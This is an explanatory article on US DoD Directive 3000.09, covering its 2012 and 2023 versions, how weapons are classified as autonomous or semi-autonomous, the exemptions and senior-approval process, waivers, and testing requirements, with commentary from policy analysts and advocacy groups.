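# DoD Directive 3000.09 and the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment"

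## What is Directive 3000.09, and why was it written?

DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the United States Department of Defense's internal policy on weapons that can carry out part or all of an attack without a person directing each step. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version on 21 November 2012. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the second, which took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive's best-known sentence requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also sets testing requirements, and three senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. The Department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered it to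 rewrite the directive.

### An order to the Department's own staff

A Defense Department directive is an order from the top of the Department to the rest of it. Under the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), which governs the Department's policy documents, a directive sets policy, assigns responsibilities and delegates authority. Only the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary may approve one on a subject like weapons autonomy. To direct the public or another government agency, the Department has to publish a regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations instead.

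Directive 3000.09 is Department of Defense policy, not a statute, so the Department's leaders can revise or cancel it without a vote in Congress. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) lists only parts of the Department as recipients: the Secretary's office, the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the defence agencies. The CIA and the police are not included. Human Rights Watch (2023), in a review written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, objected to this limit. The CIA has played an active part in the use of armed drones, and Human Rights Watch and the Clinic found no government-wide policy that would cover autonomous weapons at the CIA, in law enforcement or at the border. A drone that falls under the directive when an Air Force squadron uses it could therefore be exempt when the CIA uses the same model.

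Within the Department, Directive 3000.09 covers the design, development, purchase, testing, fielding and use of these weapons, and it applies to both lethal and non-lethal force. The law of war binds American forces with or without the directive. The directive requires everyone who authorises or operates these weapons to follow that law, and it requires the services to have lawyers review each weapon.

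The 2026 rules limit a directive of this type to twelve pages and bar it from including procedures. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 is about twice that long, and much of it is procedure. To comply, a rewrite would have to move the approval process into another document or obtain an exception.

### From the first text to the second

Neither version has a preamble explaining what prompted it, so the reasons have to come from the purpose clause and from people close to the drafting. In the summer of 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Department, urged it to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", according to a notice the Federation of American Scientists published a week after Carter signed the directive. The technology was still young. Kahn points out in *A Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical for U.S. Global Leadership* that researchers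 at Stanford and Google were only then teaching an algorithm to recognise cats in pictures without labelled examples. She describes the directive as pre-emptive regulation, meant to let innovation go ahead quickly as well as safely. On that account, the Department wrote the rules partly so that it could build the weapons that critics fault the directive for permitting.

The Pentagon's policy office produced the 2012 directive, and Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who worked there, led the working group that drafted it. The group had few precedents, since international talks on autonomous weapons did not start until November 2013 and, according to Human Rights Watch, no other country had yet published such a detailed policy. Michael Horowitz, the official who later took charge of updating the directive, called the 2012 text "in many ways the world's first policy statement on autonomous weapon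 systems" in an interview for FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) was set to expire on 21 November 2022 unless officials reissued, cancelled or recertified it within five years. On 8 May 2017 the Department issued "Change 1". A note in the amended *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* describes the edits as administrative updates to titles and references, but does not mention that they also removed the expiry clause. Human Rights Watch describes the 2017 step as a reissue for another five years, but the amended document contains no such term. The Department's general rule that it should update or cancel a directive within ten years still applied.

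The Department of Defense reissued the directive in January 2023, two months after that tenth anniversary. Its press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, gave the ten-year rule as one reason, along with changes in the Department and in the world. Hicks also cited "dramatic advances in technology". In the Department's own news story, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an unnamed official called the update "a clarification, not a major change".

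The directive needed updating partly because the Department had changed since 2012. The 2012 text required approval from three officials, including the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, a post the Department split in two in 2018. The Department had also adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and created a chief digital and AI officer in 2022, and the old text had no link to either. Scharre (2023) reviewed the new version clause by clause in *Noteworthy*, a publication of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and noted a more basic gap in the 2012 directive, which set up a review without specifying where to send a request for one. The new version names the office and creates a working group to advise on which weapons need review.

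"Clarification" slightly understates the revision, because Scharre also found substantive changes. The 2023 text loosens the policy by exempting more defensive weapons from senior approval than the 2012 text did. It also tightens the policy by requiring a weapon to complete its attacks within a geographic area its commander intends, where the 2012 text mentioned only time. Human Rights Watch agreed with the officials that the core of the policy had not changed, and considered that the revision's main flaw.

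### The problem the directive addresses

In the purpose clause of both versions of the directive, the guidelines are meant to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements.

A failure, in the directive's glossary, is any real or perceived loss of a weapon's intended function, or its inability to perform as designed. The glossary gives a list of causes and leaves it open-ended. Some can arise with no enemy involved:

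- human error
- faulty interaction between people and the machine
- malfunctions
- degraded communications
- mistakes in the software code

Others are an enemy's deliberate work:

- cyberattacks
- infiltration of the industrial supply chain
- jamming, which drowns a signal in noise
- spoofing, which feeds a system false signals
- decoys
- other countermeasures or actions

The list ends with unanticipated battlefield situations. About half of the named causes are deliberate actions by an opponent, and a weapon that works perfectly on a quiet test range may still fail in any of those ways.

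An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. It includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the commander's intent and the rules of engagement (the orders that tell forces when and against whom they may use force) allow. The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage" to unintended targets, and the 2023 definition covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that this change narrows the directive to cases where a machine aims at the wrong thing, and leaves out a strike on the right target that wrecks civilian infrastructure nearby. An official told the group that the Department had meant to broaden the term. The worry looks overstated, since both versions also include unacceptable collateral damage, words that Human Rights Watch leaves out of the passages it quotes.

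Both definitions depend on what people intended. A weapon that destroys exactly what its commander wanted destroyed has not failed under the directive, even if it selected the target and the moment by itself. Many campaigners object to a machine making that selection at all, however reliably it does so. The 2023 glossary adds that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and that it does not mean never engaging targets.

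### Three kinds of weapon, and the "loop"

A weapon's category depends on who selects the target. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person does. The usual example is a "fire and forget" missile. A pilot picks out an enemy aircraft and launches the missile, which steers itself the rest of the way.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. Gregory Allen's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (CSIS) gives the Israeli Harpy drone as an example. People choose the region it searches and the onboard library of radar emissions it looks for. In its autonomous mode, the drone circles that region for up to nine hours, waits for emissions that match the library, and then flies at the source and attacks it, without anyone having chosen that particular radar.

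Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons that a person monitors, able to stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against missiles and aircraft, and the Army's Patriot air defence system can both work this way. The computer may select and fire at an incoming missile by itself while the crew stands ready to intervene.

A weapon's sophistication does not determine whether it counts as autonomous. Allen uses the Harpy, which is decades old, to show that ordinary software is enough for autonomy. A missile that used AI only to improve its flight path would not count as autonomous. Saxon (2016), in *A human touch*, explains that the drafters based the definition on selecting and engaging targets because they wanted to focus on the lethal function, where human judgment and the law of armed conflict apply. He doubts that the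 distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons will remain workable. The Department classed its long-range anti-ship missile as semi-autonomous, though by his account it can fly hundreds of miles after release and then identify and destroy a target without human oversight.

Public debate mostly uses phrases that appear in neither version of the directive. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches semi-autonomous weapons to a "human in the loop", operator-supervised ones to a "human on the loop" and fully autonomous ones to a "human out of the loop". These phrases have misled people who ought to know the policy well. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. Allen replied that Pelini was "simply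 wrong", because the policy held no such requirement and even exempted some defensive uses of autonomy from senior review. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence website, objects instead that talk of a loop implies continuous human oversight that even conventional weapons do not have.

### Escalation, and a dispute about what the text does

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether intended or not. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre discusses the fear of a "flash war", in which machines on opposing sides react to each other so quickly that the fighting widens before people can control it. Kahn lists preventing accidents that lead to inadvertent escalation as one of the directive's aims, although the purpose clause mentions only unintended engagements.

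Whether the directive could prevent such a thing depends on what kind of rule it is, which informed readers dispute. One view is that it mainly specifies who must approve a weapon. Scharre himself took roughly this position in C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019), arguing that the directive lays out a process for reviewing weapons but does not settle the Department's policy on autonomy and human control. The Congressional Research Service states that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch adds that the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

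Scharre, by contrast, thinks the directive does limit the weapons themselves, no matter who approves them. He reads the 2023 clause on time and geography to mean that the Department "cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography". Allen accepts that the directive bans nothing, but thinks the approval process is demanding enough to hold weapons back in practice, because a sponsor needs considerable evidence to satisfy two under secretaries and one of the country's most senior officers.

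## Which weapons need senior approval, and which are exempt?

Until at least 2019, no weapon had to go through senior review. A Pentagon spokesperson confirmed this in 2019, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*. Either no programme had combined a high degree of autonomy with the power to kill, or the Deputy Secretary had waived the review for any that did. Horowitz later told FedScoop, before the directive was reissued in 2023, that no part of the Department had triggered the full process. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, the Pentagon declined to comment on specific weapons. The lack of reviews is probably due largely to how the directive sorts weapons before any senior official sees them.

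### Weapons outside the directive

Some weapons need no senior approval under the directive because it does not apply to them. The 2023 version excludes cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions an operator steers by hand (such as wire-guided missiles), mines, unexploded ordnance, and anything that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion is new since 2012 and matters mainly for targeting software.

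The directive excludes mines, even though a mine goes off without anyone deciding to attack that particular ship or vehicle. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, explain that most discussions of autonomy leave mines out because they are simple and predictable and stay where someone put them. They treat the encapsulated torpedo mine as an exception, since it opens when a ship passes and releases a torpedo to chase a nearby target. The United States has retired its own, but Russia and China have such mines in service. A literal reading of "mines" would exclude this weapon from the directive too.

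Weapons that need senior approval must get it twice, before "formal development" and again before fielding. Formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B for major programmes and after the preliminary design review for others. Laboratory work and early experiments come earlier and need no senior approval. The 2023 glossary defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use. This includes prototypes, so a service cannot avoid the second review by sending a weapon to a war zone and calling it a demonstration.

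### The flow chart

The 2023 version has a one-page flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. It applies when someone proposes an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, or a modification of an existing one, for formal development or fielding. The chart has four questions, and a "yes" to any of them sends the weapon to the ordinary acquisition process.

1. Does an earlier senior approval already cover the weapon, or do its sponsors intend it only for semi-autonomous use? The second half of this question is the broadest of the four exemptions in paragraph 1.2.d. It covers lethal and non-lethal force, in attack or defence, against people or objects. The only condition is that the weapon has no mode in which its sponsors intend it to work autonomously.
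2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends people's ships, aircraft, vehicles or bases? To qualify, it must select only materiel targets (equipment, not people). It must also be for local defence against attacks that are "time-critical", meaning that they leave little time to react, or that threaten to saturate the defences by sheer numbers.
3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends deployed drones or uncrewed vessels? It must again select only materiel targets.
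4. Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets? Some forms of electronic attack, such as jamming a radar, fit this description. The weapon needs no supervising operator and no defensive purpose, but using it on people would take it outside the exemption.

A weapon that gets four "no" answers goes to the three senior officials for approval. If they refuse, the chart ends with the instruction "Do not develop or field the system."

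The service that wants a weapon still makes the first judgment about which category it falls into. The 2012 text did not require the service to record that judgment, a gap that Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) describes as a missing box on the acquisition checklist. The 2023 text requires the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment to add one, so that programmes document any claim to an exemption before formal development and again before fielding. The new working group gives advice only when a service or agency asks, and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* reported that Horowitz indicated the group would not make decisions itself.

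### A formation of tanks, or a model of tank

Most hard cases are about whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. The glossary defines a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets" without further operator input. This includes operator-supervised weapons, because their operator can stop an attack but does not have to approve it.

A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator selects, choose when to fire and steer itself to impact, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage.

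A weapon could meet the definitions of both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous weapon, because the first is based on what the weapon can do and the second on what people intend it to do. Whether such a weapon is exempt depends on intention, specifically whether it has a mode "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system".

A specific target group is a discrete set of targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class or type of target, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. A pilot who fires several missiles at a flight of bombers on radar has selected a specific target group. If a commander instead sends out a drone to destroy any bomber of that model, the commander has selected only a type and the drone selects the specific targets, which makes it autonomous. The 2012 directive used the term without defining it,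 which Scharre reports caused considerable confusion. He considers the new definition the most significant clarification in the 2023 text.

"Fire and forget" missiles are difficult to classify because many of them cannot detect their target when they leave the aircraft. Scharre and Horowitz describe a pilot attacking an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot judges from its radar track, speed, altitude and identification signals that it is a legitimate target, and launches. A missile that locks on after launch carries no data about that particular aircraft. It flies to a point in space, turns on its seeker and searches for anything that matches its parameters, and the pilot cannot call it back.

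Such a missile counts as semi-autonomous because of how the crew uses it. They time and aim the shot so that the aircraft they chose should be the only one in view when the seeker turns on. The glossary's definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes homing munitions whose users rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the selected targets. The same missile would no longer meet that definition if a crew fired it towards a busy area in the hope that it would find a target.

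Scharre and Horowitz argue that a weapon's physical limits usually keep crews to its intended use. The American HARM missile, which homes in on radars, has a range of about 90 kilometres and stays in the air for roughly four and a half minutes, so it is wasted if there is no radar in front of it. The Harpy can fly 500 kilometres at no more than 185 kilometres an hour, which gives it at least 2.7 hours to search for a radar, even with a seeker no more sophisticated than the HARM's.

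Scharre has compared a homing missile to a dog that police send after a suspect (quoted in Lipton 2023, The New York Times). In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz pointed out to Schneider that nobody supervises a radar-homing missile after launch, and that the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital. The missile still counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target.

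### Five weapons

The Phalanx is a Gatling gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships from missiles and aircraft at close range. A sailor normally controls it directly but can switch it to an automatic mode when there are more threats than a person can track. In automatic mode it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, but it is exempt from senior approval because it fires at objects to protect a crewed ship from a saturation attack. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, says it is exempt because it is "purely defensive". That is a little too simple, since a defensive gun that selected people as targets, or that no operator could stop, would need senior approval.

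A lock-on-after-launch missile such as the AIM-120, which American fighters fire at other aircraft, is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior approval as long as the crew launches it at aircraft they have chosen. Scharre and Horowitz would still call a missile semi-autonomous if it had automatic target recognition, provided it used the technology only to hit targets a person had selected.

A loitering munition like the Harpy, which searches for and attacks any radar of a given type, needs senior approval because the munition, not a person, selects the individual radar. Adding a data link that let an operator abort the attack would make the weapon operator-supervised but would not exempt it, because the weapon is for attack, not defense. A munition that used an image classifier to find one model of enemy tank would also need approval, because it would select the individual tank. The United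 States once had a similar weapon, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which Scharre and Horowitz describe as loitering. It was in the inventory in the 1980s and left in the 1990s, long before the directive existed.

A drone with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs senior approval unless its autonomous mode fits one of the defensive or non-lethal exemptions. This applies even if people choose the targets on most of its missions. Scharre mentions Aegis and Patriot as systems with several modes. Both can still fall under the exemption for defending crewed ships and bases, so his comment that any weapon with an autonomous mode must be reviewed is too broad on its own.

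Anduril's Altius drones are harder to classify. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack or abort. If its sponsors intend to use the drone only in that way, it is semi-autonomous, even if its software could do more. A unit that later wanted to let the drone choose its own targets would need senior approval first. Both versions of the directive require combatant commanders to ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon outside its exemption without that approval.

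The fifth case is an older weapon with new software, and the answer depends on what the upgrade does:

- If it gives a non-autonomous weapon the ability to select its own targets, the weapon needs senior review as though it were new, unless a defensive or non-lethal exemption applies.
- If the three officials have already approved the weapon as autonomous, it needs a new review only when the change takes it outside what they approved. The 2023 text lists five things to compare: the algorithms, the missions, the operating environments, the targets and the countermeasures that an enemy is likely to use.
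- If the weapon was exempt and still meets the conditions of its exemption, it remains exempt. A faster tracking program for the Phalanx would not trigger senior review.

The test for approved weapons is whether they "substantially differ" from the earlier version, but the directive doesn't specify how much difference is substantial. If developers retrain a machine-learning system every few weeks, each version might differ little from the previous one, yet the system could end up far from the version that officials approved. The sensible comparison is with the approved version, as the wording also implies.

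### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The two versions draw the boundaries of senior review differently:

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Targets of exempt defensive weapons | Any target, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets" | "Materiel targets" only |
| Defence of bases with people in them | Static defence | Static defence, including by networked weapons located elsewhere |
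| Defence of ships, aircraft and vehicles with people aboard | Weapons on board | Weapons on board, networked weapons, or both |
| Defence of deployed drones and uncrewed vessels | No exemption | Exempt if operator-supervised and limited to materiel targets |
| Weapons with both modes | No explicit rule | Senior approval, unless another exemption applies |
| Changes to an approved weapon | No explicit test for repeating the review | New review if the weapon differs substantially |
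| Semi-autonomous weapons on drones that lose communications | Must not select and attack new targets by themselves | No equivalent rule |

Scharre concludes that the new wording on human targets leaves the substance unchanged, because he reads "materiel" as the military's term for equipment as opposed to people. Both wordings leave autonomous weapons that target people outside the defensive exemption, so those weapons need senior approval but are not banned. Exempt weapons can still kill people under either wording, because a crewed aircraft or tank counts as equipment.

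The wider defence exemptions matter more. By Scharre's account, the 2012 text required an exempt weapon's supervisors to be in the same place as the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz called this physical access perhaps the most important feature of the defensive systems then in use, because a person beside the weapon can override the hardware even if the software has failed or an enemy has hacked it. The 2023 revision, which came from Horowitz's office, exempts networked weapons that have no such person nearby.

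Breaking Defense concludes that a remote weapon could go on firing after the network failed, with nobody able to see what it was doing. That could save lives if an enemy jammed the network just before a missile attack. It could also kill people if the weapon malfunctioned, and Patriot launchers did fire in error in 2003. The directive's definitions give some reason to doubt that such a weapon would be exempt. An operator-supervised weapon has to let its operator intervene "in the event of a weapon system failure", and the glossary lists degraded communications among the causes of failure. A weapon that nobody could stop after it lost its link arguably does not meet the definition, although the text does not address this case directly.

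The exemption for defending drones is new and looser than the one for defending people. Scharre noticed that it is not limited to local defence or to time-critical or saturation attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". In enemy territory, he argued, almost any weapon on a drone could count as defending it. His example was a robot dog carrying supplies, which could have an autonomous cannon without senior approval and fire it at a tank formation it wandered near. The exemption does lack those limits, but the cannon would still need an operator able to stop it and would still have to pass the Department's ordinary tests and legal review.

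The lost rule on communications had a narrower purpose. In 2012 the Department of Defense required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to plan for a broken or degraded link. The weapon was allowed to continue towards a target that an operator had already selected, but not to pick a new one. Just Security describes how some versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the connection, as the rule allowed. In Ukraine, where jamming is constant, Horowitz told Schneider that some weapons can now finish the last kilometre without a link, perhaps using an onboard library of permitted targets. Such a weapon would have broken the 2012 rule if it used its library to switch to a different vehicle.

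Under the 2023 text, a drone designed to choose new targets whenever the link failed would have an autonomous mode, so it would still normally need senior approval. The 2012 rule had the same result, because it was a condition of the exemption and not an absolute ban. However, the 2023 text no longer explicitly requires designers of exempt drones to prevent this behaviour from arising by accident. More general requirements, such as minimising failures, now have to cover this risk.

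### Does "semi-autonomous" conceal autonomous weapons?

Gubrud (2015) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the semi-autonomous category includes weapons that in effect choose their own targets. He pointed out that a semi-autonomous weapon may have every technical ability of an autonomous one except target selection, and that an operator can select targets before the weapon starts searching for them. The weapon can then go on what he called a hunting mission without senior review.

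Gubrud's main example was the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, whose classification Saxon also questioned. In the manufacturer's video, the missile avoids unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet, identifies one ship among several and plans its final approach, all without contact with a human decision-maker. In December 2013, Gubrud asked officials from the Pentagon's research agency whether it was an autonomous weapon, and they did not answer. The Pentagon later confirmed the classification when a New York Times reporter asked.

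Gubrud's deeper point is that the missile itself makes a decision under uncertainty, even if a distant person named the intended ship. Its computers compare radar and infrared signals with a database and score how well a ship matches the description. If the score passes a threshold, the missile attacks. The threshold must be set below complete certainty, or the missile would never hit anything. Gubrud proposed a simpler test, "autonomy without mystery", under which any weapon that operates without further human intervention is autonomous. Many existing missiles would count as autonomous under this test, so he suggested that a treaty should list the older or defensive types that states could keep.

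Scharre and Horowitz reply that a definition this broad misses what is new. Germany's Wren torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres and then homed in on the noise of a ship's propeller. If homing counts as selecting a target, autonomous weapons have existed for about seventy years and the debate is "a lot of fuss for nothing". They think the human's decision matters most. A submarine captain who fired a Wren had already found a ship and decided to sink it, whereas someone who launches a Harpy knows only that it will attack a certain kind of radar somewhere in a wide area. To clarify this, they proposed defining a weapon as autonomous if its purpose is to attack targets that no person has specifically chosen.

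Gubrud was not persuaded. He wrote that if a weapon is semi-autonomous whenever a human nominates the target, the Terminator might qualify. He also answered that the controversy was about the future, not old torpedoes.

Scharre and Horowitz have the stronger argument about short-range missiles. A missile with a few minutes of fuel and a narrow field of view has little chance to do anything the crew didn't intend, which makes it meaningfully different from a Harpy. But their argument depends on those physical limits, which mostly don't apply to a missile that flies hundreds of miles and then has to find its target among a group of ships. Whether that missile attacks the chosen ship depends much more on its recognition software. Under the directive, it can still count as semi-autonomous if its users "maximize the probability" of a correct match, but the directive doesn't specify how high that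 probability has to be.

One of Gubrud's questions was whether an operator could select a target merely by naming its type. The 2023 text rules that out with its new definition of a specific target group. A change to the definition of "target selection" may have made matters less clear. In 2012 the term meant the *determination* that a target is to be engaged, and in 2023 it became the *identification* of a target for engagement. A determination sounds like a human decision, but the same glossary allows a semi-autonomous weapon to identify at least potential targets by itself.

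Neither change specifies how long a selection lasts. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones can tell those tanks from others of the same model, they are still attacking the group that a person selected. If they can recognise only the model, they are searching an area for a type of target, as an autonomous weapon does. The stricter reading would require senior approval for that swarm, but the brigade could argue that it was exempt because the 2023 text sets no time limit on a selection.

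## What must be shown before such a weapon is built and fielded?

Suppose the US Army wants a drone that hunts mobile air defence launchers. A commander chooses an area ten kilometres on each side and sends the drone to search it for up to forty minutes. Onboard software checks the camera image for one model of launcher, and when it finds a match, the drone dives into the vehicle. An operator can call off the attack while the radio link works, but no person chooses the individual launcher. Because the drone selects its own targets and is built to attack, it fits none of the exemptions, so the Army needs senior approval to develop it and again to field it.

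The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the senior review as a secondary one, in addition to the standard weapons review. The Army therefore also has to take the drone through the ordinary acquisition process, which has its own tests and paperwork.

### Permission to develop

This drone costs too little to be a major acquisition programme, so its formal development begins after the preliminary design review. The Army needs the first approval at that point, when it has a design and some experimental results but no finished weapon.

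The Army sends its request to the Under Secretary for Policy, marked for the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. The 2023 directive requires approval from that under secretary, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second-highest-ranking officer in the armed forces. Any one of them can block the drone, and the directive sets no deadline for their decision.

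The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group supports the three officials. The Under Secretary for Policy appoints its chair. The other members come from the offices for acquisition, research, legal affairs, AI and operational testing, and from four parts of the Joint Staff, including the Chairman's lawyers. Every member must be a federal employee or on active military duty, which rules out contractors and outside experts. The Army has no seat, but it can ask the group early whether the drone needs senior review and what problems the reviewers are likely to raise. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that experts and advocates saw the group as a central clearinghouse. The group and the flow chart turned the "amorphous" review of 2012 into a procedure that a programme could follow.

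### Seven checks, then seven more

The officials have to verify seven points before development and seven before fielding. The subjects mostly match:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of judgment | Demonstrations have shown that the equipment, doctrine and training let them do so, and let them follow the law of war and rules of engagement |
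| Time and area | The weapon will finish attacks within the time and area its users intend, or else stop or ask | No separate check |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the planned way of using it account for this risk | No separate check |
| Safety and security | The design minimises the probability and consequences of failures | Safeguards against accidents, tampering and cyberattack are in place, and so is a system for monitoring changes |
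| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon under those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Training | No separate check | Operators and commanders have training and doctrine that explain the weapon's abilities and limits |
| Controls | No separate check | Trained operators can understand the controls, see the weapon's status and switch functions on and off |
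| AI | Plans exist to follow the Department's AI principles | The use of AI in the weapon will follow those principles |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a legal review |

Before development, the officials judge a design and a set of plans. To pass the check on non-targets, the Army would have to explain how closely a vehicle must match the stored images before the drone attacks it. With a high threshold, the drone will pass over launchers half hidden under trees, while with a low one it may dive on a lorry with a similar outline. The directive requires the design to account for this risk consistently with the commander's intent. It doesn't specify a threshold, so the officials have to decide whether the Army's choice is good enough.

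The AI check applies the Department's ethical principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governability is the most concrete of these for a weapon, because engineers must make it possible to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. If the enemy jams the radio link, the drone can meet that principle only through limits engineers built in beforehand.

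### Permission to field

Soldiers can fly the drone in tests and exercises without the second approval, but the Army needs it before putting even a prototype into operational use. For this approval, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research under secretary, and the other two officials stay the same.

By the second review, the Army must have demonstrated that soldiers can use the drone with appropriate judgment, given the actual controls and training. A design could pass the first review because the plans included a clear display, then fail the second because operators in trials could not tell whether the drone was searching or attacking.

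The list of checks before fielding omits two of the early ones, the limit on time and area and the risk to non-targets. The time-and-area limit still applies as general policy for all these weapons, but the officials who clear the drone for combat don't have it as a separate item on their list. Years may have passed since the first approval, and engineers may have rewritten the software many times, so a careful reviewer would check both points again, though the directive does not require it.

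The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees trials of weapons under realistic conditions, does not sign either approval. The director has a representative in the working group, whose advice the three officials can accept or reject.

One of the fielding checks is also out of date. It requires security features that comply with documents including the manual of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the Department's old process for setting military requirements. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, a new process replaced it in January 2026.

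### The waiver

If the military need is urgent, the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review, but the Army cannot request the waiver itself. It has to persuade one of the four officials who conduct the reviews to do so: the under secretaries for policy, acquisition and research, or the Vice Chairman. If two of the three officials on a review favoured the drone and the third refused, either of the two could ask the Deputy Secretary for a waiver, as long as the need was urgent.

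The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review after the emergency. A separate law covers reporting waivers to Congress. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) counts the waiver among the policy's "significant loopholes".

The Deputy Secretary can waive the two approvals and the checks that go with them, but the waiver does not cover the testing rules, the time-and-area limit, operator training or the services' duty to have lawyers review each weapon. After a waiver, the Army would still have to test the drone and train its crews, but it would no longer have to convince three senior people outside the Army that it had done so. The loss of that outside check matters most in an emergency, when the Army has the strongest reasons to cut the testing short.

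### Finish, stop or ask

The directive does not require a commander to be able to predict which vehicle the drone will attack. The closest requirement is that a weapon complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and within any other relevant constraints. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator before continuing. This requirement also applies to semi-autonomous weapons.

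Suppose the drone finds a launcher in the thirty-ninth minute of its forty-minute limit and needs two more minutes to reach it. It must either abandon the attack or request more time from the operator. If the enemy has jammed the link, it can't send the request and must abandon the attack.

The rule sets no maximum area or duration for a search. Searching a box ten kilometres on a side for forty minutes complies if the commander intends it, and so does searching one 300 kilometres on a side for nine hours. Scharre is right that a weapon with no limits at all could not comply, but the commander sets the limits, within whatever the three officials approved. The commander's ability to foresee the result falls quickly as the box grows. A recent reconnaissance photograph might show most of the vehicles in the smaller box, which covers 100 square kilometres, but the larger one covers 90,000, and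 nobody could know what would drive through it over nine hours.

It is also unclear when the time limit starts, because the glossary doesn't define "engagement". If an engagement begins when the drone locks on to a vehicle, the drone could search for as long as its battery lasted and still comply. If it begins when the operator activates the drone, the limit also covers the search. The second reading fits the rule better, since a limit that started only at lock-on would do little to keep the weapon within its users' intentions.

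The area limit also depends on the drone's navigation. An enemy who broadcasts false satellite signals could make the drone calculate that it is inside the box when it is several kilometres outside. An onboard clock is harder to interfere with. The risk of such interference is one reason the directive's testing rules give so much weight to what an enemy might do.

### Testing rules for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon

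The testing rules also apply to weapons that are exempt from senior review, whichever route a programme takes through the acquisition system and whether or not the Pentagon's central testing offices oversee it. For example, a software update for the Phalanx gun is subject to the testing rules, even though the gun does not need senior approval.

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through verification and validation, which check that it meets its specification and suits its purpose. It must also go through developmental tests, in which engineers find out whether it works as designed, and operational tests, in which troops like those who will use it try it under realistic conditions.

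"Realistic" conditions include an enemy who adapts. The tests and training together must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated against adversaries who take practicable countermeasures. For the Army's drone, a team playing the enemy might park launchers in barns, build plywood decoys or drape netting over lorries to give them a launcher's outline. The team would then have to change its methods after seeing what worked, because a fixed set of decoys would test the drone only against an enemy who doesn't adapt.

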